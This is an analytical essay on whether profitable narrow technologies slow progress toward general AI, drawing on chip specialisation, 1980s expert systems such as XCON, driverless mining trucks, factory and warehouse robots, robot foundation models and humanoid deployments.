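Chipmakers were poorly placed to lose sales. The cost of a leading-edge factory and its manufacturing process was growing by about 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5%. At those rates, that cost roughly doubles as a share of the market's revenue in a decade. Of the 25 companies making the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, three were still trying to keep up in 2018. Intel had lengthened the time between chip generations from two years to three, and its chief executive said that customers were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four.

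These figures are better evidence of the order of events than of how much harm the lost sales did. Rising factory costs and physical limits would have slowed universal processors even if no customer had left. However, the model gives a reason to expect the loss to last. Programmers must rewrite software for a specialised chip, at an estimated $11 a line, or about $500 million for a program the size of Microsoft Office. This expense discourages users from leaving universal chips, but it also discourages those who have left from returning, even if universal chips start to improve quickly again.

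Thompson and Spanuth predicted a split between a fast lane of applications with their own chips and a slow lane of applications left on universal ones. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* gives databases and climate models as two of their examples of the slow lane. Database calculations gain little from specialised hardware, even though databases have plenty of users. Climate models would gain a lot, but they have too few users to pay for a chip.

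### From games to general models

The history of graphics chips is evidence that narrow products don't always hold back general AI. The chips began as a narrow product for drawing images on a screen, and desktop gaming gave them a large market. They run at a lower clock speed than universal processors but do far more calculations at once. A graphics chip that Thompson and Spanuth examined could do 3,584 in parallel, compared with 28 for a universal processor.

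Few programmers used that power for anything except graphics, because the chips were so hard to program. CUDA, a system for programming Nvidia's graphics chips, made other uses much easier. In 2012 the creators of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, used graphics chips to train a far larger neural network than they could otherwise have trained in the same time. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in a leading contest, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. Every winner over the next few years also used neural networks trained on graphics chips.

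Gamers had thus paid for a component that AI researchers could reuse. Without it, somebody would have had to spend $30 million or more on a specialised chip when other methods outperformed neural networks, and few investors would have taken that risk. Once AlexNet had shown the demand, companies paid for such chips. Google calculated in 2013 that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. To avoid the expense, it designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that runs only neural networks.

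Nvidia also expanded beyond games, the market that paid for its early chips and is now a small part of its business. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, of which data centres supplied $107.6 billion, or 93%. Its net income was $65.3 billion. A year earlier, gaming had brought in $4.3 billion of the company's $57.0 billion in quarterly revenue, according to Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* (2025).

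Sales of custom AI chips have also grown quickly. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated for the research group Epoch AI that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power is about that of two million of Nvidia's H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips, including those that connect computers in a data centre, rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026).

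Under the 2018 cost assumptions, a run of 800,000 chips would make specialising worthwhile for a speed-up of only 2.1 times, even if universal processors were still improving by 48% a year. The comparison is loose, because developing an advanced AI chip costs much more now and Google's realistic alternative is a graphics chip rather than a universal processor. Still, it shows that AI now uses chips in far larger volumes than those that once kept specialised chips out of the market.

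Specialisation is continuing within AI. Martin (2026) reports in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* that Google's eighth generation of TPUs is the first to come in different versions for different work, such as large-scale training and real-time reasoning. But the more specialised chip does not always win. Nvidia's chips can run a wider range of software than TPUs, and Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that the company is extending its lead from training models to running them.

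The first half of the prediction came true, as applications with enough demand got their own fast-improving chips. But the largest of those applications was itself general. A TPU can do only a narrow range of arithmetic, yet the model running on it may write a contract and then debug a program. The universal processor lost users to specialised hardware, and that hardware made general AI models affordable. Whether narrow products slow generality therefore depends on which layer of the technology is meant, the chips or the models that run on them.

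The new platform also ties developers to one design. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an interview summarised by 龙玥 (Long Yue), in *SemiAnalysis创始人*, that developers shape their models to suit particular chips. In his example, the Chinese company DeepSeek designed its model around one generation of Nvidia hardware, and the model runs poorly on TPUs. A developer with a radically different model might find that no affordable chip suits it.

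### Where AI software differs from chips

The model depends on the fact that a specialised chip cannot be improved after it is made. By contrast, a company that builds a legal assistant on a foundation model can move it to a better one next year. Patel estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year. If a specialised system stood still while general ones improved at that rate, a twofold advantage would break even over less than four months. In practice the legal assistant would gain much of the improvement, so fast general progress discourages specialised AI products less than it discouraged specialised chips.

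The effect on funding also differs. A customer who switched to a specialised chip usually bought less from the universal chip's maker, but the legal assistant's owner may keep paying the general model's developer, so the fragmenting cycle may never start.

The formula for T does not apply to software, because it assumes that each extra copy costs a substantial sum to make, $50 in the chip example. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing, and T approaches infinity as κ approaches zero. The fixed cost is usually lower too. In the chip model, the number of copies needed is proportional to F, so cutting the development cost from $30 million to $300,000 would reduce the 167,000 copies to 1,670. Where developers can adapt a model that cheaply, small niches can support specialised products even while general systems improve fast.

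The rule also measures performance by speed at a job that both chips can do. Universal processors could already run almost any program, and each new generation ran programs faster. A new general AI model may do work that its predecessor could not do at any speed, and doing the old task faster does not help a customer who wants the new work done.

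## AI research after the expert systems of the 1980s

AI first became a sizeable business in the 1980s, with expert systems. These programs each did one specialist's job, such as diagnosing an infection or judging a loan application, by applying rules that engineers had collected from human experts. Some of them saved their owners millions of dollars a year. By the 1990s, several of the field's founders were complaining that AI had given up on general intelligence and settled for narrow tools. This episode is the closest thing there is to a test of whether narrow success can divert a whole field.

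### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part went. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and began using his program, first called R1 and later XCON, in 1980.

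XCON took in a customer's order and produced diagrams of the finished computer. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules. A simplified rule might be: if the order includes a disk drive that has no place yet, and a cabinet has a free slot, then put the drive in that slot. The program compared its rules with a description of the order, applied one that matched, and updated the description. Other rules then matched, and the cycle continued until every part had a place. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) explained that the rules contained enough knowledge of VAX computers to lead the program straight to an acceptable arrangement, without trying several and picking one. That knowledge was useless for anything except configuring DEC's computers.

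By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and Middlesex University puts the saving at $25 million a year. DEC built related systems around it. In 1989 these systems together had about 17,500 rules and an estimated net return of more than $40 million a year, according to a paper from that year cited in Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

The rules were expensive to maintain. After seven years XCON alone had 6,200 of them, and engineers changed about half each year, or roughly 12 every working day. DEC eventually designed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it, mainly to make changes easier. The system was still worth having, but DEC had to keep paying to update it because it kept changing the computers that the rules described.

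The part of an expert system that applied the rules was more general than the rules. Teknowledge, a company founded by Stanford researchers, built its products on EMYCIN, which was the medical system MYCIN without its medical knowledge. But engineers still had to get new rules from each customer's experts, so adapting a system to each customer remained expensive.

### The boom and the collapse

A list from the period includes more than 130 expert systems in use, for jobs as different as choosing foundation piles and advising farmers when to sell grain. A credit-analysis system at Dun & Bradstreet, with about 800 rules, agreed with the company's analysts 98.5% of the time. Membership of the field's American society rose from about 5,000 to 16,421 in 1987, and most of the newcomers came from industry and government agencies. Nilsson, who directed the AI centre at the research institute SRI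 in the early 1980s, recalls colleagues from other departments who wanted to "sprinkle a little AI" on their proposals to attract government sponsors.

Researchers left for companies too. Some of the team behind PROSPECTOR, SRI's program for finding mineral deposits, left to sell systems for insurance underwriting and loan decisions. Gary Hendrix left SRI in 1982 to sell software that answered questions in ordinary English, and his company, Symantec, later sold antivirus programs. These moves diverted staff, but PROSPECTOR was already a specialised system, so not all of the departures were losses to general research.

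The boom years also brought money for broader research. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, with a ten-year budget of about $380 million, to build computers that could reason over large amounts of knowledge and converse in natural language. Britain responded with a £350 million programme, and the European Community and a group of American companies started their own. DARPA, the American military's research agency, used the Japanese project to help justify a large computing programme. Governments acted mainly from fear of Japanese competition, so expert-system profits were only part of the reason for this funding.

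The suppliers of expert systems did worse than their customers. Many customers found they could build their own systems on cheap workstations and personal computers, and many suppliers closed, sold themselves to larger companies or turned to other services. The technology survived as "business rules" software, which applies instructions such as ordering more parts when stock falls below 200. A narrow product can therefore keep saving its users money after most of its suppliers have left the market.

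### The two retreats from general goals

If profits had made AI researchers content with narrow systems, they should have dropped their general goals during the expert systems boom. But the largest shifts that Nilsson describes came before and after the boom.

DARPA began to shift its AI funding from basic research to military applications in the mid-1970s, before expert systems had earned much. The expert system XCON did not go into use until 1980. DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over about ten years, with few conditions. Its managers then began to demand detailed schedules, and George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, wanted work on specific military problems. That April, J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, warned researchers that DARPA was turning away from research with no military buyer. Heilmeier rejected proposals to continue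 a speech understanding programme because he regarded it as basic research. DARPA instead paid for programs that answered typed questions about naval ships, analysed aerial photographs or interpreted sonar.

AI research retreated a second time when the expert systems boom collapsed. Between 1987 and 1989, DARPA cut its budget for basic AI research and its computing programme from $47 million to $31 million, although Carnegie Mellon received more for speech recognition and autonomous vehicles. Nilsson describes researchers who stopped making bold predictions and were satisfied to add some intelligence to databases, user interfaces and other ordinary software. He blames the downturn on inflated expectations, which researchers had helped to create.

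Researchers were also under pressure to show that their methods worked. In *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, Cohen and Howe (1988) urged them to evaluate their programs systematically and gave criteria for each of five stages of research. The pressure to evaluate favoured bounded problems, because researchers could count the words a speech recognizer got wrong but had no agreed way to score general intelligence.

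Neither retreat from general research seems to have happened because sponsors were content with profits. In the 1970s, when there were no profits yet, a funder wanted useful results, and in the late 1980s sponsors were disappointed by what they had bought. Expert systems set back general research mainly because they fell short of what was promised, which led to cuts that reached basic research as well.

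### The founders' complaints and the return of the goal

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) argued that AI had moved from its original goal of building programs with people's general problem-solving abilities to building "performance programs" that were highly competent in one area. He thought the field was about to return to the original goal, and predicted that the new general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Language models that call a calculator or a search engine now work in roughly this way.

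John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that expert systems lacked common sense. According to a story that Nilsson repeats, McCarthy told MYCIN about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had no rule about who can become pregnant. Marvin Minsky, another founder, complained in the late 1990s that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", in an interview quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*.

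The complaints are good evidence that the general goal had lost standing, but weaker evidence that profit was the reason. Nilsson blamed researchers' conservatism for the focus on tools that merely help people think. McCarthy's objection concerned a technical problem that nobody knew how to solve and that more ambition would not have solved.

In 2005 Nilsson proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI, which would measure progress by the share of paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. During the same decade, a small group revived the goal under the name artificial general intelligence. One of its leaders, Ben Goertzel, chaired an institute that sponsored workshops and conferences. The group used "general" to distinguish its work from mainstream research on specialised systems.

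Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) had trouble agreeing on what would count as success. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists several proposed tests. One requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and another requires it to earn a university degree by attending classes. MIRI considered Nilsson's test harder still. Participants in one AGI workshop settled on Nilsson's goal because they thought a finer system of measurement was practically impossible. The name and the goal thus returned through researchers and small institutes, without help from the companies that had made money from expert systems.

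### Whether general AI was within reach

The critics assume that the field could have made progress on general AI if it had kept trying. The opposing view is that nobody could have built it with the methods and computers of the time, and that narrow work was the fastest way forward.

Slow computers held back some broader approaches. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared programs that applied experts' ready-made tactics with more ambitious ones that reasoned from first principles. The ambitious programs took such small steps that they were usually too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them. Expert systems were narrow partly because this let slow machines produce useful answers.

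Japan's Fifth Generation project comes closest to testing what more money would have achieved. It had broad aims and ten years of generous funding, and it built parallel computers with up to 512 processors to run logic programs. It advanced research on logic programming, but its software found no notable applications, and ordinary workstations overtook its special machines. Its failure suggests that a larger budget for general AI in the 1980s would mostly have bought more logic-based systems. The project is poor evidence about other methods because it barely tried them.

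Expert systems did not shut out neural networks, the method that eventually worked. An influential two-volume work on neural networks appeared in 1986, near the height of the expert systems boom. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) notes that many of the key ideas behind deep learning, which uses large neural networks, date from the 1950s and 1980s. Researchers could not apply them at scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data, better software and graphics chips whose development had been funded by sales to gamers.

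If universal processors improved by 52% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 22% a year from 2004 to 2012, they became roughly 210 times faster. A training run that took one week on a 2012 processor would have taken about four years on a 1995 one. Graphics chips widened the gap further. A laboratory with more money could have bought more processors, but hardly enough to make up the difference.

Narrow research supplied some of the missing pieces. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began WordNet in 1985 as an aid to searching dictionaries by meaning. Other researchers later used its groups of related words to organize ImageNet, the picture collection used for the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. In American government tests reported in 2007, seven programs recognized faces in different lighting as well as or better than people did when false alarms had to be kept low. The best methods learned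 from very large sets of examples. Bounded tasks like these let researchers measure their progress, and learning from data turned out to raise their scores.

The opposing view is therefore right that general AI was probably out of reach in the 1980s and that work on bounded problems helped to bring it closer. But this is a case for narrow research more than for profits from narrow systems. Today's general models learn from data and contain nothing like XCON's hand-written rules. Government agencies and universities supported much of the work on speech, vision and language, and DEC was under no obligation to spend any of its $40 million a year on it. The complaints about the loss of interest in the general goal are right, but that loss probably caused a delay much shorter than the decades between the boom and the first general models.

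### Company research and the range of topics

Klinger and colleagues tested whether commercial interest narrowed research in the later boom that deep learning started. They sorted AI papers from a large online archive by topic and measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed. They also compared papers that involved private companies with the rest. The diversity of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Company research was less diverse than university research and more influential, judged by citations and collaborations. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other AI methods, social and ethical questions, and uses such as health.

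The study gives two economic reasons for this. A researcher who keeps working on a second-best method bears the cost, but everyone benefits from that work if the leading method later disappoints. Competing firms also prefer the line of research that pays soonest, even when another would be worth more in the long run. Both reasons apply to a profitable method whether the products built on it are narrow or general.

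Research that covers fewer methods can still produce more general systems. The study appeared before ChatGPT, and the method companies were concentrating on became the basis of today's general models. In this boom, commercial interest reduced the variety of research but probably sped up work on general systems, because it directed money, data and chips toward the method that could produce them. Expert systems, by contrast, had attracted money to a method that could not produce general systems.

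Klinger and colleagues see a danger in committing to one design. If deep learning reaches a limit, researchers will need ideas from outside it, and fewer people will have been developing them. AlphaGo, for example, combined neural networks with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead through possible moves. Concentrating on the most profitable method could thus speed up progress toward general AI for years and then slow it down, even if every company involved is still trying to build it.

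## Mines, factories and warehouses: automation on closed sites

XCON worked because engineers had described in advance every part it might have to handle. A driverless haul truck also depends on preparation, but the mining company can change the site itself. It owns the roads, decides who may use them and can move them to suit the trucks.

### Preparing a mine for driverless trucks

Every truck in Komatsu's system carries a detailed map of the haul roads, loading areas, dumps and refuelling points. Satellite positioning locates the truck on that map, radar and lasers detect obstacles, and a central controller sends the truck a route over a wireless network, according to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*. The digger operator has a touch screen showing the position, direction and speed of nearby machines.

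Mine managers also control who comes near the trucks. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) advises planners to keep driverless machines apart from staffed ones where possible, control access to the area and consider separate roads for light vehicles. If part of the system fails, the machines should shut down safely. Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line* says that anyone who enters the zone of a Caterpillar fleet carries a device that stops every autonomous machine in the area.

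A mine is still a hard place to drive. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes trials of YuGong, a Chinese system, at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The temperature fell to −42°C, and snow, fog and dust reduced visibility. The roads had no markings, and at the dumps the cliff edge kept moving as trucks tipped more material over it. The trucks slowed down in bad conditions and stopped when a person crossed their path. Slowing and stopping are acceptable in a mine because the only traffic behind a stopped truck is usually another truck under the same controller.

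YuGong's developers describe starting work at each new mine as cumbersome because they have to adjust the system with local data, but they had still installed it at more than 30 mines by 2024. They suggest a foundation model for mining to reduce these adjustments.

### What mining companies gain

Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck at its iron ore mines in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more than a conventional truck, and that loading and hauling each tonne cost about 15% less. Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans* cites a Chinese coal association's estimate that operating costs fell by about 8% in mines that adopted such trucks. Caterpillar advertises a 20% cut in costs and a 30% rise in productivity, but its figures deserve the least weight because it sells such trucks. Rio Tinto was a buyer, though it also had an investment to justify.

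In the Yimin trial, Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for the driverless mining company Waytous, ran five trucks that each carry 220 tons. A truck's maximum daily trips rose from 26 with a driver to 35 without one, and fuel use per ton fell by more than 12%. Human crews lost two hours a day to shift changes, but working those hours at the old pace would have added only about two trips, or about a quarter of the gain. The rest came from faster trips, with higher speed limits, quicker loading and less waiting at the digger. Much of the benefit depended on coordinating the whole site, which is easier when one company controls it.

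These gains go to mining companies, and the evidence that truck makers also profit is indirect. Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, became Caterpillar's first commercial-scale customer in 2012, and Caterpillar (2026) announced in March that it had renewed the agreement for three mining operations. Fortescue has 14 years of its own records and would be unlikely to renew if the trucks lost it money. Caterpillar also wants to have more than 2,000 driverless trucks at work by 2030, up from 690 at the end of 2024, and would be unlikely to expand that much if it expected to lose money on them.

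Komatsu began selling its system in 2008 and put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in April 2026. By then, according to Komatsu, its customers had moved 11.5 billion tonnes with the system. But most of the recent growth has been in China. The research firm GlobalData's yearly count also includes trucks that are equipped to run without drivers but don't yet do so.

| July of | World | China | Everywhere else |
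|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The world totals come from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024) and *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and the earlier figure for China comes from Mining Technology. China's fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years, while the fleet elsewhere grew by about a fifth. Suppliers report higher totals. International Mining (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company EACON had delivered more than 3,000 driverless trucks worldwide. Gonzalez (2026), in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*, reports that its rival CiDi has shipped more than 1,900. Together the two companies claim about 4,900, which is hard to reconcile with GlobalData's count unless many of those trucks went abroad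 or have not reached a mine that GlobalData tracks.

Even so, autonomous machines made up only about 4.2% of the trucks, drills and loaders at the working mines Mining Technology covered. A maker of autonomous trucks could therefore grow for years by selling only to mines.

### Why the truck makers widened their systems

For several years Caterpillar did little to widen its system, even within mining. In 2017 it announced that it had adapted the system to a Komatsu truck, and Fortescue then automated a fleet with both brands, but little more work on rival brands' trucks followed. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) gives several reasons: Caterpillar and Komatsu were both working at full capacity to automate their own trucks, the pandemic delayed large projects, each variant of a rival's truck needed different treatment, and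 customers wanted battery trucks.

A full order book thus helped delay a modest step, from one brand of truck to another, by up to eight years. This is a trade magazine's opinion, and nobody has separated the effect of the orders from that of the pandemic. But it is the clearest sign in mining that profitable narrow work can slow efforts to broaden a product.

The delay ended when rivals entered the market. By November 2025 EACON had more than 2,000 driverless trucks running in China, more than Caterpillar and Komatsu combined, and its system worked on several makers' trucks. By then Caterpillar had won a contract to automate more than 90 trucks, both its own and competitors', at two South American iron ore mines. At Roy Hill in Australia, the Swedish equipment company Epiroc had converted 54 Caterpillar and 24 Hitachi trucks. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion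 tonnes* (2026) reports that these trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes. In July 2024 Caterpillar and Komatsu had made 74% of the driverless trucks whose brand GlobalData knew. Two years later the Chinese makers Tonly and LGMG ranked first and second.

Both older firms are now moving into quarries, which have fewer truck-hours over which to spread the cost of preparing a site. Caterpillar's first quarry customer, Luck Stone in Virginia, began with four trucks working ten hours a day. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* contrasts this with mines that run more than 100 trucks around the clock. A hundred trucks working 24 hours provide 2,400 truck-hours a day, while the quarry's four provide 40. If preparing either site cost $5 million, spread over five years of daily work, the cost per truck-hour would be about $1.14 at the mine and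 $68 at the quarry.

A quarry therefore needs a system that is cheaper to install. Komatsu sells one made with Pronto, a Silicon Valley start-up. According to Heavy Equipment Guide, it needs neither extensive site infrastructure nor a dedicated control centre. The truck follows mapped routes but relies more on its own sensors and computer. *Luck Stone, Caterpillar expand supply partnership* (Cassels, 2026) reports that Caterpillar is developing a lighter version of its own system with Luck Stone and will supply two more of that company's sites. Caterpillar (2026) announced that in May it also signed up a limestone quarry in Michigan.

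Construction sites come next. Komatsu is working with TIER IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software, on three driverless dump trucks for quarries and construction sites, with a target of 2027 (The Construction Index, *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems*, 2026). Caterpillar has started working with FieldAI, whose robots run on models meant for many kinds of machine. *Caterpillar and FieldAI Advance AI-Powered Jobsite Tech* (Calloway, 2026) describes early uses such as site inspection, with no announced price or location. These projects widen the machines' operating domain but keep them on private sites and leave driverless freight on public roads to other firms.

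Much of the technology for this expansion came from outside mining. International Mining expects better cameras, lasers and software from the car industry to reach mines. YuGong's developers used recordings from public roads to help simulate fog, rain and snow in a mine. In these examples the more general research helped the narrow product, though haul trucks may yet contribute something to open-road driving.

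Some suppliers are specialising further. EACON (2026) has put its software on a battery-powered truck that has no cab and can drive in either direction. A truck that needs no seat, windscreen or turning space can suit a mine better than a conventional one, but it would be harder to use anywhere that sometimes needs a driver.

### Robot arms in fixed cells

Factories took this approach decades before mines did. In a typical welding cell, a conveyor brings each car panel to the same spot, clamps hold it still, and a robot arm moves through positions an engineer has stored. If every panel arrives in the right place, the arm may not need a camera. A fence keeps people out, and opening the gate stops the arm.

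The robot arm is often the smaller part of the bill. The buyer also needs a gripper, clamps, conveyors, safety equipment, programming and testing. By a common rule of thumb, a finished cell costs about three times as much as its arm. Halving the price of a $50,000 arm in a $150,000 cell therefore cuts the total by only a sixth.

The case for buying a more general robot depends on how often the work changes. Suppose that refitting the $150,000 cell for a new product costs $40,000, while a general robot costs $200,000 and needs only $5,000 of work for each new product. The general robot becomes cheaper at the second change. If it worked at half the speed, the factory would need two, for $400,000. Refitting both would cost $10,000 each time, and the fixed cell would remain cheaper until the ninth change. A car factory that makes one model for six years may never make nine changes, but a workshop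 with a new order every month would make them within a year.

Factories with long production runs have supported a large industrial robot industry. *World Robotics 2025* (International Federation of Robotics, 2025) reports that 542,000 industrial robots were installed in 2024, 54% of them in China, and that about 4.7 million were in use worldwide. But annual installations had stayed between about 520,000 and 560,000 since 2021. In this flat market, robot makers have more reason to look for new kinds of work for their machines than mining equipment makers do, since most of the world's haul trucks have yet to be automated.

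The Japanese company Fanuc is a comfortable incumbent. In the year to March 2025 it earned an operating profit, after research spending, of about ¥159 billion on sales of ¥797 billion, a margin of 20%. Only part of that profit came from robots, because Fanuc also makes machine tools and the computers that control them. It could have afforded to pursue general-purpose robots on a large scale, but it built its business on reliable robot arms for factories. In December 2025 it announced that it would work with Nvidia on AI for its robots, a field in which start-ups and research laboratories had already spent several years developing models.

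In October 2025, ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering group and another of the largest robot makers, agreed to sell its robot business, valued at about $5.4 billion, to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The business was profitable, with sales of $2.3 billion in 2024 and an operating margin of about 12%, but its margin was lower than that of ABB as a whole. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, presented the purchase as part of a plan to combine robots with artificial superintelligence.

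The sale fits two of the channels, and it shows how assets can pass from an owner who has lost interest in generality to one who has more. ABB had a profitable narrow business but did not want to finance its expansion into something broader. SoftBank wanted to finance that expansion and was willing to pay 2.3 times annual sales for factories, engineers and customers that would have taken years to assemble.

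### Amazon's warehouses

In an ordinary warehouse, workers walk the aisles to find each item. Amazon automated this walking first. In 2012 it paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots drove under shelves, lifted them and carried them to workers who stood still. The robots followed markers on the floor inside an area closed to people, and central software planned their routes, much as it does for trucks in a mine.

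Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, when it had robots in more than 300 buildings. It also introduced DeepFleet, a model that directs the robots' traffic, and expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. People in its warehouses still did much of the work of taking single items off shelves, putting new stock away, packing awkward goods and clearing faults.

Picking is harder to redesign than walking because Amazon does not choose the shape of most of what it sells. One compartment may hold a book, a soft toy and a bottle, with the wanted item underneath. In May 2025 the company introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that pushes items aside to make space. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses and called a person for any item it could not move.

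A robot that can handle 75% of items will complete a smaller share of orders by itself if the remaining items arrive mixed with the others. If every order had four items, each with an independent 75% chance of suiting the robot, it could complete only about 32% of orders alone. Amazon can avoid some of this problem by sending difficult items to other stations, so it can again choose between a more capable machine and a better arrangement of the building.

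After automating the movement of shelves, Amazon extended its automation one task at a time. In August 2024 it also hired the founders of Covariant, a start-up that trained general models for warehouse robots, and licensed the company's models. The deal is evidence that an incumbent was interested in more general systems, but not that it reinvested profits from robots, because Amazon could have paid for the deal with money from its stores and cloud services.

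After Amazon bought Kiva, it stopped offering Kiva's robots to other companies, which slowed their spread at first. Quiet Logistics, a warehouse company that had relied on the robots, responded by developing its own, and this work became Locus Robotics. Locus's robots travel among workers in ordinary aisles, which suits customers who cannot rebuild their warehouses. Amazon's decision to keep a successful narrow product to itself encouraged a rival to build one that required less preparation of the warehouse.

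### Training one model for many robots

A robot foundation model replaces separate programs with one neural network. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to connect pictures and text. They then collect demonstrations, often by having people steer robots by remote control. Each moment of a demonstration includes the camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", the position of the robot's joints and the movement the person chose. Training adjusts the network until it predicts that movement, or about the next second of movements, from the images, instruction and joint positions.

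Robots have different numbers of joints, so developers need a common format for movement data to train one model on several kinds of robot. One method records only how the gripper moves, turns and opens. Another gives every robot as many entries as the most complicated one needs and fills the spares with zeros. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, took the second approach in 2024 with π0, a model it trained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven kinds of robot doing 68 tasks.

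*Open X-Embodiment* (Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, 2023) describes the first large test of whether robots could share data. A group of laboratories combined more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For laboratories with little data of their own, which would have found specialised development hardest, a model trained on the shared collection succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the method they had been using. For laboratories with plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on their own robot alone, and only a much larger model gained from the extra data.

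*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) compared a general model with specialised policies, programs that turn what a robot senses into movements, built from scratch. Each method learned a new task from between 10 and 150 demonstrations. On simple jobs with a single instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, a specialised policy did at least as well as the general model. The general model did better when there were several objects and the robot had to follow the wording of the instruction. It was also the only method to succeed at least half the time on every task.

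A robot that succeeds in half its attempts is useful to researchers but nearly useless to a factory. If a robot handles 1,000 parts a day and succeeds with 95% of them, a worker has to deal with 50 failures, which takes an hour and forty minutes at two minutes each. At 99.9%, there is one failure a day. A fixed robot cell can reach 99.9% because engineers have removed most of what could go wrong. A general model therefore has to match that rate or be flexible enough to cover the cost of the worker who handles its failures.

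Small tests also make these comparisons less certain than they look. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. With 25 successes in 50 attempts, the range narrows to about 36% to 64%. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) addressed this problem with about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which policy they were testing.

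The institute trained its general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained them further on each new task. These models generally beat policies trained on that task alone, and they were more robust when the researchers changed the conditions. They needed only a third to a fifth as much new data to match a single-task policy. Without the further training, the general models had mixed results.

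The saving applies to the last-mile cost. If a task needs 600 demonstrations and each costs $20 to collect, the data costs $12,000 for a single-task policy and $2,400 to $4,000 for a general one. The saving of $8,000 to $9,600 is small compared with the price of a robot cell, which also includes grippers, safety equipment and testing. General models will save buyers much more if they also make clamps and conveyors unnecessary.

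### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots are the most ambitious attempt to automate work without redesigning the workplace. Their makers argue that a machine shaped like a person can go wherever people work, because buildings, tools and vehicles already suit the human body. The robots' first paid jobs required much less versatility than that.

At a BMW factory in South Carolina, humanoid robots from the start-up Figure took metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture, where a standard robot arm welded them. Figure (2025), in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment, or about 72 parts an hour. Although a humanoid has a general-purpose shape, this was a narrow deployment because the robots did the same task in the same place all day.

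Agility Robotics put its humanoid, Digit, to work in 2024 at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Digit carried plastic boxes between wheeled robots and conveyors, and by November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 of them. Agility charged GXO by subscription. The job existed because GXO had already automated the steps before and after it, while people still moved the boxes in between.

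Tesla's Optimus robot was further from paid work. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. The same month, Tesla said it would stop making two of its car models and use their space at its California factory to build Optimus. Tesla was giving up part of an established product line to pursue a more general product, but its profits came from cars that people drive, so this is not a case of narrow automation funding general automation.

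Customers let humanoids into their buildings for these jobs, and GXO paid for the work. Figure and Agility both depended on investors' money, so the jobs don't show that either company was profitable. A wheeled base with one or two arms might have loaded the same parts or carried the same boxes, so the argument for the human shape also remained untested.

### Whether the incumbents' restraint mattered

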